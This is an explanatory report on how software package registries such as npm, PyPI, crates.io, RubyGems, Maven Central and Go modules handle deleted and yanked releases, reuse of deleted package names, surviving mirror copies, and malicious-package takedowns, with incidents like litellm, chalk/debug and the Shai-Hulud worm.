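A package with even one dependent therefore can't be unpublished, however recently it was published. In the earlier example, library B depends on package A, so as npm's policy is written, A's author couldn't unpublish a faulty 1.2.1 even five minutes after releasing it. The author could instead publish a repaired 1.2.2, which B's version range accepts, and deprecate 1.2.1. If an author deprecates a whole package, npm removes it from search results.

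npm handles some requests outside these rules. Copyright owners can use its takedown procedure, and people whose privacy a package violates can write to its privacy team.

### Deleting and yanking on PyPI

The owner of a PyPI project can delete a single file, a release or the whole project. PyPI's *Storage Limits* warns that only an administrator can reverse a deletion, and that deleting a release breaks installs for every project that pinned it. The owner decides whether to delete anyway.

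Deleting a release from PyPI removes it from the index, but the file stays on PyPI's storage servers, where anyone with its direct address can still download it. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national computer emergency response team, deleted a package from the practice copy of PyPI and could still install it with uv. Of the four package managers tested, only uv skipped the index, using the direct address recorded in its lockfile.

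Yanking is milder than deletion. Stufft (2019) designed it in *PEP 592* for owners who discover that a release is broken. New projects will install the release if it is left in place, but deleting it breaks projects that have pinned it and work despite the fault. A common case is a release that drops support for an older version of Python without declaring it, so installers on that version select it even though it doesn't work there.

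When an owner yanks a release, PyPI marks its files in the index, with a reason if the owner gives one. An installer must then ignore the release if any other version satisfies the request. Otherwise, it may refuse the request or install the yanked release, preferably with a warning. Stufft wanted a person who requests the release today to get an error, but a build server following instructions written months ago to still get the file. He suggested two ways for an installer to tell these cases apart: accept a yanked release only if the request names that exact version, or only if an existing lockfile lists it.

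Owners can reverse a yank. Mirrors may omit yanked files, but if they copy them, they must keep the yanked mark. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends yanking releases that are broken, violate their own compatibility promises or contain a security flaw.

Some maintainers have found yanking too weak. In the discussion *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, one describes a problem with PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose only source distribution left on PyPI was for a very old version, 0.1.2. On systems without a suitable wheel, such as 32-bit Windows, `pip install torch` picked that version even after the maintainers had yanked it, because nothing else matched. Users kept filing bug reports, and the maintainer thought deletion was the better solution. PyPI's current documentation describes stricter behaviour, in which an installer uses a yanked release only if the request names its exact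 version.

### The proposal to limit deletion on PyPI

*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed that project owners on PyPI should be able to delete a file only within 72 hours of uploading it. After that they could only yank it. Owners could still delete pre-releases, the trial versions published before a finished one, at any time. They could delete a release only if every file in it qualified, and a project only if every release did. PyPI's administrators could still delete anything.

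Woodruff and Challande list four deletions that had disrupted other people's work:

- In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" designation on PyPI, without realising that all its old releases would go too. This broke pytest, a testing tool, among other projects, and administrators had to restore the releases.
- In April 2023, the maintainers of codecov deleted it after a long deprecation period. Many users had never noticed the warnings, which appeared in the logs of their build servers. The maintainers then published a single new release, so projects that had pinned an old one stayed broken.
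- In June 2023, python-sonarqube-api lost every release before 2.0.2. Its maintainer also rewrote the version history in the source repository, which made it harder for users to work out what had changed.
- In June 2024, the owners of PySimpleGUI changed its licence and deleted nearly all earlier releases, at a time when users downloaded it about 25,000 times a day.

They also argued that deletion hampers investigations. When a release is deleted, outsiders can't easily tell whether a maintainer was tidying up or an attacker was hiding evidence, and they lose the sample they would need to examine.

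The proposal's only test was age, although npm also uses dependents and downloads. PyPI can't reliably count a package's dependents, because a Python source distribution may determine its dependencies by running a program, and PyPI would have to run strangers' code to learn them. Counting dependents would also let anyone block a deletion by declaring a dependency, as the `everything` package had done on npm. A download limit wouldn't protect specialised packages that matter a great deal to their few users.

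The most serious objection concerned storage. By default, PyPI limits each project to 10 GB, including yanked files. Some projects with very large wheels delete old files to make room for the next release, since a request for more space can take a long time or fail. In the discussion of *PEP 763*, one participant argued that deleting an old release does less damage than being unable to publish a new one, because users can keep their own copies of old releases. Woodruff replied that he knew of more public cases of damage from deletions than from blocked releases, but he conceded that this might only be because users outnumber maintainers and complain more loudly.

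Participants suggested that PyPI could stop counting yanked files towards storage limits, raise the limits for verified organisations, or let owners mark files as "pending deletion". Administrators could then remove the marked files when space ran short, and installers could warn anyone who had pinned them.

Another participant wanted to keep deletion for releases that accidentally contain passwords or personal data. This objection was weaker because, as a reply in the *PEP 763* discussion pointed out, the files remain accessible after an owner deletes them. An owner who needs them gone has to ask an administrator anyway, and the proposal still allowed that.

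Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025. Woodruff had come to think that a PEP, a document in the Python community's standards process, was the wrong place to set one registry's policy and couldn't settle the storage question. Donald Stufft, who would have ruled on the proposal, thought the question did suit a PEP because it affects the whole community and has no objectively correct answer. He favoured a limit on deletion in the abstract, but wrote that he couldn't imagine accepting one while projects needed deletion to manage their storage. Storage therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than any belief that owners should be free to delete.

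### PyPI closes old releases to new files

PyPI did restrict what owners can add, with the 14-day limit on new files that took effect in July 2026. PyPI says its developers first discussed the idea in January 2024 and dropped it because some projects relied on adding files later. They returned to it in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

A database query in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that, over roughly a year, 1,295 projects had added a file 14 or more days after a release. The developer who ran it expected two or three projects a day to hit the new error until authors got used to issuing a new version instead. Attendees at a packaging meeting at the PyCon US 2026 conference considered that acceptable.

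The rule also prevents some cases that would confuse administrators. Without it, an attacker could poison only one file of a release, so the same version would harm only some computers. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

The change caused errors on the practice copy of PyPI, where some projects repeatedly upload the same version to test their publishing procedure. Their tools can skip a file that is already there, but PyPI checks the release's age and returns an error before it checks whether the file exists.

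An owner who deletes a file from a month-old PyPI release can't upload a replacement, because PyPI never accepts the old filename again and no longer accepts new files for a release that old.

### Rust, Ruby, Java and Go

PyPI is unusual in letting package owners delete their packages freely. Woodruff and Challande compared 13 registries and found that only four allowed this: PyPI, RubyGems, and the registries for Perl and Lua. That count was too high, because RubyGems had introduced a limit by April 2024.

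Owners couldn't delete their own packages from crates.io, the Rust registry, until it added a delete button, announced in *crates.io* (Bieniek, 2025). Owners can now delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, the package must have a single owner, no dependents on crates.io and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since its publication, so a ten-month-old package qualifies only if it has had fewer than 5,000 downloads in total. npm counts only the past week's downloads, so a once-popular package that has fallen out of use may pass npm's download test but fail the one on crates.io.

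The delete button on crates.io removes a whole package. To withdraw a single version, a publisher can yank it, which works much as it does on PyPI. *Publishing on crates.io*, part of the manual for Rust's package manager, Cargo, explains that projects with an existing lockfile can still install a yanked version, but new lockfiles won't include it. The manual also warns authors who accidentally upload a password not to rely on yanking, because it doesn't delete any code.

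According to RubyGems, the command `gem yank` takes a version out of the index and, since April 2015, also removes the file. An author who expects this to work like a yank on PyPI, which leaves pinned installs working, would break those installs by yanking a version.

Owners can yank a Ruby release themselves for 30 days after publishing it, but after that they have to ask RubyGems' support staff. One maintainer discovered the limit when trying to remove an old version with several bugs, and complained in rubyFeedback (2024), *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*. The maintainer didn't want to be associated with code they no longer looked after. RubyGems staff replied that users expect old versions to have bugs, and that deleting one "breaks untold numbers of people" who could otherwise have upgraded in their own time. They agreed that a serious security flaw or a legal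 problem can justify deletion, but wanted to be involved because such cases usually require other steps too.

Maven Central is the strictest. Sonatype, which runs the registry, tells publishers in *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* that they can't change or delete a published component, even if they notice a bug within minutes. It gives the example of a program that works around a bug in version 1.3 of a mathematics library. If the library's author quietly fixed 1.3, the workaround would start to cause errors. Java build tools also download each release once and then use the local copy, so a changed release wouldn't reach people who already had the faulty one. Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components* tells authors to publish a corrected version and announce it to their users.

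Go authors can't delete the module proxy's copy of their code. They can instead use a "retract" directive, which Denbraver describes, to declare that people shouldn't use a version or range of versions. The retracted code stays available, as a yanked release does on PyPI. Go also has a checksum database, a public record of the expected hash of each module version. By default, Go's tools check newly downloaded modules against it, so an author can't substitute different code under an old version number without causing an error.

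| Registry | Who may remove a release | Until when | What remains installable | Reuse of name or version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | The owner, if no package on npm depends on it | 72 hours; later only with a single owner and under 300 downloads in the last week | Deprecated releases; unpublished ones are gone from npm | Version never; name after 24 hours |
| PyPI | Any owner | No limit | Yanked releases, if a project names the exact version; deleted files, by direct address | Filename never; name at once, by anyone |
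| crates.io | The owner, whole packages only | 72 hours; later only with a single owner, no dependents and under 500 downloads per month of age | Yanked versions, for existing lockfiles | Name reuse left open when the team proposed deletion |
| RubyGems | The owner; support staff for older versions | 30 days | Nothing from RubyGems after a yank | Names are generally first come, first served |
| Maven Central | No publisher | Never | Every release | A published version can't change |
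| Go modules | No author can remove the proxy's copy | Never | Retracted versions, from the proxy | Checksum database exposes changed code |

### When a stranger takes a deleted name

PyPI's deletion page, which a user quotes in *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*, warns that deleting a project makes its name available to any other user. The new owner can publish releases under that name as long as the filenames differ from the old ones. Build servers, scripts and other packages may still request the deleted package by name, and they will then receive the new owner's code.

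*Revival Hijack*, published in 2024 by the security company JFrog, tested this with a harmless package. The researchers published version 1.0.0 from one account, deleted the project, and published version 4.0.0 from a second account. On a machine that had the original installed, pip listed 4.0.0 as an ordinary update, and the upgrade command installed it without warning that the owner had changed.

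An attacker had already done the same with pingdomv3, a package for using a website-monitoring service. Its author had not updated it since 2020. On 27 March 2024 the author published a last version that told users to stop using it, and three days later deleted the project. Almost immediately, an account called Jinnis published version 1.0.0 under the same name, with the original code. The malicious version followed on 12 April. It checked whether it was running on Jenkins, a system for automated builds, and if so fetched further code from a server and ran it. JFrog got only empty replies from that server, so the attacker's aim is unknown. PyPI removed every version and blocked the name.

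JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted project names that a stranger could register. More than 22,000 remained after the researchers excluded spam and malicious packages and kept only those with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. Owners and administrators removed an average of 309 projects a month.

JFrog tested whether anyone still requested these names by registering some of the most downloaded ones in May 2024 and uploading empty packages under them. After three months, the packages had almost 200,000 downloads in total.

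Much of that total came from one package, jaydebeapi3, which had 178,359 of the 199,931 downloads (89 percent) on JFrog's list of the ten most downloaded names. A popular programming editor was still recommending jaydebeapi3 five years after the package's owner had deleted it. The second name on the list had 7,748 downloads and the tenth had 395. Some of the downloads will have come from mirrors and malware scanners. Most deleted names therefore probably attract little traffic, but an attacker can reach many users with a single name that a widely used tool still recommends.

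JFrog's figures are too low in one respect. The researchers gave their packages the version number 0.0.0.1 so that machines with the original installed wouldn't treat them as an update. An attacker would choose a very high number and reach those machines too.

Language models are another source of requests for deleted names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of the package names that models suggest to programmers, found at least 23 that had hosted malware before npm or PyPI removed them. npm had put its own placeholders on 13 of these, so nobody else can publish under those names. Another 15 suggested names belonged to unpublished npm packages. The study also tracked names that models had made up. Within six months, people had registered about 1 percent of them, and at least one of the new packages carried malware.

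JFrog wants PyPI to stop allowing the names of deleted projects to be reused. PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names, and JFrog points out that adding each deleted project to it would prevent the attack. Denbraver also considers retiring names permanently the safest practice, but thinks reuse is unlikely to cause problems on registries that let owners delete only little-used packages. npm roughly fits that description, because its conditions for unpublishing keep most widely used names from becoming free. But a ban would also keep useful names unavailable because someone once registered them for a test or a joke.

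When JFrog reported the problem in June 2024, PyPI's security team replied that PyPI warns owners before they delete a project and that nobody can replace an existing version. The team added that the community had discussed limits on deletion since 2022 without reaching a conclusion. An owner who wants to retire a package can keep its name, and so avoid the problem, by yanking its releases instead of deleting the project.

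## Which copies survive after a registry removes a release?

When a registry removes a release, copies tend to survive on mirrors that download the registry's new files but don't apply its deletions. They also survive on Go's module proxy, which keeps the modules it has served. A release that was online for only a few hours is less likely to survive, because many mirrors never copied it.

### Why deletions don't reach every mirror

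A mirror's operator runs a program that checks the registry at intervals and downloads anything new. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* that PyPI's mirrors work this way but check at different intervals, so some are further behind than others.

Suppose package A from the earlier example were on PyPI, and a mirror copied release 1.2.1 at ten on Monday morning. At noon, PyPI removes the release. When the mirror's program next runs, it checks for new files and finds none from A. To remove 1.2.1, it would also have to compare the mirror's files with PyPI's current list and delete any that are no longer listed. Not every mirror does this, and Guo and colleagues mention that bandersnatch, a common tool for copying PyPI, may leave deleted packages in place.

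PyPI sends mirrors no formal notice when it removes a malicious package, according to *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). To find out, mirror operators have to follow security news or check the registry's list.

Mirror operators can have good reasons not to copy deletions. Registries don't let authors change a published file, so a mirror has little need to check old files again. A mirror that deletes whatever the registry deletes also repeats the registry's accidents. During the left-pad episode, such a mirror would have dropped left-pad within hours, and its users' builds would have failed too.

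A mirror can also copy only part of a deletion, because it holds both an index and the files. If the program removes 1.2.1 from the index but leaves its file on the disk, someone who asks for the newest version of A gets 1.2.0. A project whose lockfile contains the file's direct address on the mirror can still download 1.2.1.

An author who removes a faulty 1.2.1 can therefore limit its use by also publishing a repaired 1.2.2. The mirror will copy 1.2.2 like any other new file, and installers that accept a range of versions will install it instead of 1.2.1.

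### Malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors

Researchers can use malicious packages to measure how many copies survive, because PyPI removes these packages and security companies publish their names. In the 2023 study, Guo and colleagues collected 2,035 malicious PyPI packages and looked for them on 14 mirrors, most of them in China. Tsinghua University's mirror in Beijing had 1,661 of them, or 81.6 percent. Beijing Foreign Studies University's mirror had 80.5 percent, and the technology company Tencent's had 66.9 percent. Three others had between 11 and 22 percent, and the remaining eight had less than 5 percent each. Alibaba's mirror, Aliyun, had five packages, or 0.25 percent.

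The paper's introduction gives 89 percent for Tsinghua and doesn't explain the difference. The 81.6 percent figure is more credible because it matches the counts in the results.

Even 81.6 percent is probably too high because of how the researchers collected their samples. They took the names of most packages from a security company's database and tried to download each one from the registry. If it was gone, they looked for it on the Chinese mirrors run by Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban. A package missing from all of these could enter the collection only if somebody had saved it elsewhere. When the researchers then searched mirrors for surviving copies, they included some of the mirrors where they had already found packages.

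This doesn't explain the gap between the mirrors, though. The researchers had used Alibaba's mirror as a source too, and it still had only five of the packages.

Two later studies with the same lead author scanned some of these mirrors again. Guo and colleagues checked five mirrors on 1 May 2024 using PackageIntel, a system that gathers reports of malicious packages from security blogs, social media and databases. They found just over 1,000 malicious packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PyGuard, a detector that combines known patterns of malicious behaviour with a language model, and reports over 4,500 malicious packages on six mirrors.

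| Mirror | Search published in 2023 (of 2,035 packages) | Scan of 1 May 2024 | PyGuard scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 781 | 1,039 |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 9 | 1,034 |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 168 | 1,225 |
| Douban | 369 | 53 | 1,219 |
| Huawei | 88 | no figure | 2 |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The PyGuard total of 4,520 counts many packages more than once because it adds up the figures for six mirrors. Tencent and Douban have almost the same number of packages, as do the two universities, which suggests that much of their content overlaps. There could be as few as 1,225 different packages, the figure for Tencent alone.

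The scan is also older than the paper. Guo and colleagues say they ran it at the same time as a trial of PyGuard on new PyPI uploads, which lasted from March to June 2024, so it doesn't show what the mirrors held in 2026.

A detector can also mistake harmless packages for malicious ones. In its best test, PyGuard wrongly flagged 2 of 2,394 harmless packages. At that rate, scanning all 400,000 or more packages on PyPI would produce over 300 false alarms. But full mirrors contain the same harmless packages, so false alarms should have appeared on Aliyun and Huawei too. Aliyun had one hit and Huawei had two, so false alarms can't account for much of the total unless those two mirrors are far from complete.

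In every scan, Aliyun had almost none of the removed packages and Tsinghua had hundreds or more. The table doesn't show a trend, though. Beijing Foreign Studies University's count goes from 1,638 to 9 and back up to 1,034, although the last two scans were only months apart. The researchers were probably looking for different sets of packages each time.

### Downloads after discovery

In the 2023 study, Guo and colleagues also compared how long 861 malicious packages were available before someone reported them with the time from the report to the last recorded download. The time after the report was longer for 622 packages, or about 72 percent. It exceeded two months for 40 percent of the packages. One of them, colorwed, was downloaded 1,605 times after its discovery.

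The researchers calculated this figure from PyPI's public download log, which Google Cloud hosts. The log records requests to PyPI's own file servers, so it doesn't include anyone who installed a package from Tsinghua's copy. *PackageIntel* mistakenly cites the figure as the share of malicious packages that remain on mirrors.

Some of the late downloads may have happened before PyPI removed the package, because the study used the date of the report rather than the date of removal. Others were probably requests to a deleted file's direct address, which still works on PyPI.

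The same problem affects another of the study's arguments. Thirty-seven of the malicious packages had versions that were on none of the 14 mirrors but had been downloaded within the past six months. The researchers inferred that other mirrors must still have them. That may be true, but the downloads were from PyPI's servers, so they aren't evidence for it.

A late download also doesn't mean that a person ran the malware. A single request from a researcher three years later would make the second period three years long. Of the downloads the study analysed, about 81 percent came from pip, 14 percent from scripts that used a general-purpose library for web requests, and 5 percent from mirroring tools. Scripts and mirrors collect files without running them, and some of the pip downloads will have come from malware scanners.

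### Packages that left no copy

A second group of researchers had much more trouble finding removed packages. In *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) listed 23,730 malicious packages, mostly from npm and PyPI. When they couldn't get a package from an existing collection, they searched 5 npm mirrors, 12 PyPI mirrors and 6 RubyGems mirrors. They obtained 9,141 packages, or 39 percent, and had only a name and version for the other 14,589.

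Even the 39 percent overstates how much the mirrors had kept, because more than half of the recovered packages came from existing research collections. The mirrors' contribution is clearer for packages from sources that publish names but not files, such as the security companies Snyk and Phylum. The paper's counts for these sources total roughly 13,000 packages, and the researchers obtained about 2,500 of them, or 19 percent. They obtained 45 percent of the packages from a service called Tianwen, 9 percent of those from Phylum, the largest source, and none of the 664 reported by the security company Socket.

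Zhou and colleagues give two possible reasons why a package was missing from the mirrors. The package may be so old that the mirrors have since synced with the registry and deleted it, or the registry may have removed it before the mirrors made their next copy.

The second reason lends itself to a rough calculation. If a mirror updates at fixed intervals and the release appears at a random moment, then for a release that is online for less than one interval:

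chance that the mirror copies the release = time online ÷ time between updates

The harmful litellm releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A mirror that updates once a day would have had an 11 percent chance of copying them, and one that updates every six hours would have had a 42 percent chance. A mirror that updates every five minutes would almost certainly have copied them.

Even when mirrors update infrequently, at least one is likely to have a copy. If ten mirrors each updated once a day at unrelated times, the chance that at least one copied the litellm releases would be about 67 percent. A mirror that updates often and never deletes anything will collect the most malware, although its users otherwise want frequent updates.

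These figures help explain why the two groups' results look so different. Zhou and colleagues started from a list of names, whether or not a copy existed, while Guo and colleagues counted only packages they had obtained. Most of the malicious releases whose downloads Zhou and colleagues traced had been downloaded once or not at all before the registry removed them. For such releases, removal from the registry may well have been enough. Releases that survive on mirrors are more likely to have been online for a long time, and so to have had more time to reach users.

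### How Go's module proxy keeps copies

Unlike a mirror, a caching proxy copies only what someone has requested through it. Since a published release isn't supposed to change, the proxy doesn't need to fetch it again from the original source for later requests.

When a developer's tools first request a version through Go's public module proxy, which Google runs, the proxy fetches the code from the author's repository, often on GitHub, and keeps a copy. The copy protects builds if the repository later disappears, but it also keeps malicious code available.

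In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) tested how well malicious modules survive there. They studied attackers who copied legitimate Go modules, republished them under their own GitHub accounts and hid a few lines of code inside. When a program that uses such a module starts, the hidden code downloads and runs another program.

To collect these modules, the researchers first searched GitHub from March to June 2025. They followed accounts that had given approving "stars" to known malicious repositories, and found 2,113 repositories. They then examined 12.3 million entries in Go's module index, a public list of the versions that have become available through the proxy. They selected 60,232 recent modules that had the same name as a module from another owner. A scanner flagged 2,297 of them. Eight were harmless installation programs, which left 2,289 malicious module versions. Only 390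 of these matched a repository from the GitHub search.

In June 2025, 74 of these 390 repositories were gone from GitHub because GitHub or the attackers had removed them. In July the researchers requested the 74 corresponding modules from the proxy, and it supplied every one.

The researchers also report that by August, 1,586 of the 2,289 modules (69 percent) no longer had a repository on GitHub. The proxy had supplied at least 1,577 of these (99.4 percent) in July. The researchers had downloaded the other nine from GitHub after the proxy request failed.

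The paper's summary says that these modules "remained retrievable", but the 99.4 percent figure doesn't show this. The researchers downloaded the modules in July, found in August that the repositories were gone, and didn't systematically try the proxy again. Some repositories may still have existed in July, and the nine that supplied their code directly certainly did. Only the 74 show that a copy outlasted its source, and they come from a single campaign and cover a few weeks. Still, a result of 74 out of 74 leaves little doubt that deleting a repository doesn't by itself clear the proxy.

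Bae and Yagemann don't know how many developers installed the modules. The proxy had a copy, but that doesn't mean that anyone ran it.

Of the 2,113 repositories from the study's GitHub search, 1,723 had no match among the malicious modules in the index. Bae and Yagemann conclude that these never reached the caching proxy, presumably because nobody had requested them through it. The number is approximate because the two searches used different criteria. If these repositories were deleted, the proxy would have no copy, though other copies could exist.

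Deleting the repository can also make an investigation harder. Of the 2,289 modules, 1,472 had been missed by the GitHub search and were no longer on GitHub in August. Investigators who looked only on GitHub would have found no sign of these modules. Bae and Yagemann therefore advise investigators to start with the index and the proxy, and to use GitHub only as an additional source.

None of these studies covers the caching proxies that companies run for npm and PyPI, because outsiders can't search those proxies. How long a proxy keeps supplying a removed release depends on how long it stores files and whether it checks them against a list of known malware.

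### Which operators delete their copies?

It isn't clear why some mirrors have so few malicious packages. The type of operator doesn't explain it. Tencent and Alibaba are both large technology companies, yet one had 1,362 of the 2,035 packages in the 2023 study and the other had five. Among the universities, Tsinghua had 1,661 and Padjadjaran University in Indonesia had seven.

The counts most likely differ because, depending on their software or settings, some mirrors copy PyPI's deletions and others don't. But none of the researchers reports checking how each mirror was set up, and a mirror could have few of the removed packages for other reasons. It may hold only part of PyPI, or it may work like a caching proxy and never have fetched packages that its users didn't request. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find a malicious package on a mirror before PyPI removes it,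 then check the mirror again after the removal.

Some mirror operators have removed packages after researchers reported them. Tsinghua and Tencent confirmed the PyGuard scan's findings and removed the packages, according to Guo and colleagues. The paper doesn't report a response from Douban or Beijing Foreign Studies University, whose mirrors had about as many of the packages. Tencent, Douban and Tsinghua also confirmed the reports from the PackageIntel scan, but that paper doesn't report whether they deleted anything.

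After Bae and Yagemann reported the malicious Go modules, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still online, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the study's 2,289 module versions (60 percent) on the proxy. The proxy's operator can therefore act on copies that a module's author can't delete. Bae and Yagemann don't report what happened to the remaining versions. They want a public, machine-readable record of every such action, with the module, version and time, so that others can check what has been removed.

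Reports like these only get rid of the packages that researchers happen to find. A mirror that doesn't copy deletions will still pick up the next malicious package and keep it after PyPI has removed the original. Guo and colleagues recommended in 2023 that registries give mirrors a complete list of malicious packages. An operator could then delete the malware automatically and still keep releases that developers had merely withdrawn. A mirror that copies every deletion would lose those releases.

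## How are malicious packages taken down, and what does a takedown leave behind?

A registry usually takes down a malicious release within hours of the first report, which stops new installs from that registry. Machines that have already installed the release may stay infected, and the attacker keeps any passwords the malicious code sent out. Owners have to find and repair the infected machines.

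### Detection and reporting

PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to inspect. It relies on outside security researchers, who scan uploads and report malware, and on users who notice something odd. Any logged-in user can report a project through the "Report project as malware" button on its page. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), the reporter has to give a reason and link to the file or lines that show the problem. Researchers who have joined a trial can also send reports automatically.

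Scanners are fast enough to check packages soon after they appear. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) tested a scanner in which several language models share the analysis, using 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages. The scanner caught 98.4 percent of the malicious packages, wrongly flagged 0.08 percent of the harmless ones, and took a median of 4.5 minutes per package.

Even such a low error rate causes trouble at PyPI's scale, where authors uploaded more than 3.9 million files in 2025, or over 10,000 a day. If the scanner checked each file separately and made mistakes at the same rate, it would raise eight or nine false alarms a day. A registry that acted on them automatically would block legitimate projects. Toda and Mori cite an earlier survey in which registry operators named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

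The scanner also read only the files where Python malware most often starts. The harmful code in litellm 1.82.8 was in a different kind of file, so the scanner as tested would have missed it.

A user, Callum McMahon, reported the litellm malware to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how McMahon used Claude, an AI assistant, to confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious code. Claude also suggested the address for security reports. PyPI received 13 user reports in all.

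### Triage and quarantine

An administrator then checks whether the report is right. PyPI removed 38 projects for spam, malware and similar abuse in 2017, about 27,000 in 2021 and about 12,000 in 2022, according to its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler. A few volunteer administrators help him.

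Until 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly dealt with malicious packages by deleting the whole project, which is very hard to reverse. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a milder measure they began using that August. Quarantine hides a project from the index, so installers can't find it, and stops the owner from changing it. Administrators can then examine the files and either lift the quarantine or delete the project. PyPI made the controls simple enough to use from a phone, since reports often arrive at night or on holidays.

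By the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and released only one. Its owner had deliberately made some of the code hard to read, which PyPI forbids, and fixed this when asked. The administrators deleted the others.

Quarantine suits new packages that are malicious from the start. It is less precise when an attacker adds a harmful release to an established package, because the 2024 design blocked the whole project, including its old, safe releases. PyPI accepted this, expecting such cases to be rare.

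PyPI also planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. One suggested rule required reports from two people, at least one of them a trusted researcher, so a single mistaken or dishonest report couldn't block a project.

Mirrors and installers can now read a project's quarantine status from PyPI's index, as PyPI explains. A mirror could use that status to block its own copies of the project, but only if its operator has set it up to check.

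### Removal and the public advisory

If a report of a malicious package is correct, administrators delete the project and often ban its name. For a hijacked package, they can remove only the harmful releases. On npm, staff can put a placeholder under the removed package's name.

Deleted files can remain in PyPI's own storage. Fiedler said at PyCon US 2026 that deleted releases and abandoned uploads took up about 36 terabytes there, as much as all the files still available.

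Removal also doesn't warn people who have already installed the release, but a public advisory can. OSV, a public database of software flaws, includes advisories on malicious packages from a list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) covers version 6.0.0 of keyv, an npm package for storing data. It gives the package name, the harmful version and the hashes of the archive and its malicious files. Because the record is machine-readable, a program can compare it with a project's lockfile.

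The record combines reports from several organisations, and they are not entirely consistent. Amazon's report describes keyv 6.0.0 as a lookalike of the popular package, but according to the main description, attackers hijacked the genuine one. Someone who read only Amazon's report might wrongly conclude that the real keyv was safe.

Some malicious packages have no advisory. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes a group of eight npm packages that public advisories only partly covered. A tool that relies on advisories would not have warned some users of these packages.

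### What each user has to clean up

Suppose the newsletter service from the earlier example had installed keyv 6.0.0 on its build server. According to the OSV record, the service's developers should treat the whole server as compromised. They should remove the package, but there is "no guarantee" that doing so removes everything the package installed.

Developers would first have to find every affected machine by searching lockfiles, caches and stored builds. Microsoft recommends deleting cached copies and rebuilding affected programs from releases known to be good. If several servers start from the same base image, the developers should rebuild the image too, or later builds may inherit the malware.

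They would also need to use a clean computer to replace every password, token and key that the malware could have read. If one of those tokens allowed its holder to publish packages, they would have to check whether the attacker had used it.

The order of cleanup steps can matter. The keyv malware could monitor a stolen GitHub token and run destructive code when the owner revoked it. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, therefore warned against revoking the token first, although that is normally the right reaction. The advice in the OSV record, by contrast, is to replace all secrets immediately. Microsoft describes the destructive function as conditional, so it wouldn't have run on every infected machine, but Marinho's caution makes sense for anyone who hasn't yet isolated an infected machine.

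### chalk and debug, September 2025

On 8 September 2025, an attacker took over the npm account of Josh Junon, who maintains chalk, debug and other small packages. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* quotes Junon's statement that he had fallen for a convincing email about resetting his two-factor login. The attacker published malicious releases of 18 packages, containing code that ran in web browsers and tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

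In *npm Supply Chain Attack*, Harel (2025) puts the first harmful release at 13:16 UTC and the public alert at about 15:20. The maintainers unpublished the releases within another two hours, so they were available for roughly two to four hours.

The packages normally had a combined 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Semgrep (2025). That is about 31 million every two hours, but that figure covers all versions, and the harmful share isn't known. Semgrep reported that many of the harmful releases had no downloads before removal, but it wrote this on the day of the attack, so the counts may have been incomplete.

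The attacker gained only about 5 cents in one cryptocurrency and 20 dollars in another, according to a Security Alliance estimate quoted in *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025).

Unpublishing the releases didn't fix websites that already contained them. Wiz (2025) explains that if a developer had built one of the releases into a site, the harmful code ran in visitors' browsers. The site would keep serving that code until someone rebuilt the site with a safe version.

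The attack also compromised packages for DuckDB, a database program, through a second account. Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025) reports that the malicious DuckDB releases were available for seven to nine hours before deprecation, which doesn't block installs.

In June 2026, npm introduced a protection against this kind of account theft. When someone changes the email address on a high-impact account or uses a two-factor recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, according to GitHub. This gives the real owner time to recover the account before a thief can publish anything.

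### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

About a week later, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. When someone installed an infected package, Shai-Hulud searched the machine for passwords and tokens. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it used the token to release infected versions of the victim's own packages.

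Removing one release therefore didn't end the attack. If ten maintainers install an infected package before npm removes it, and each can publish five packages, the worm may produce 50 more infected releases. npm then has to find and remove each one while other people install them.

A second wave followed in November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains that this version collected a wider range of secrets, could destroy data, and changed its behaviour on build servers. According to figures from the security company ReversingLabs, reported in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026), the two waves compromised more than 1,000 npm packages and, as part of a larger campaign, exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories.

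GitHub's account doesn't give the length of time the malicious releases were available or the number of downloads. A single time span would mean little because the worm kept publishing new releases. The number of affected packages doesn't show how many machines ran the worm.

The stolen tokens were the most lasting problem. GitHub warns that an attacker can keep some in reserve and start a new campaign weeks or months later. By then, npm may have removed every infected release, and the victims may think the incident is over.

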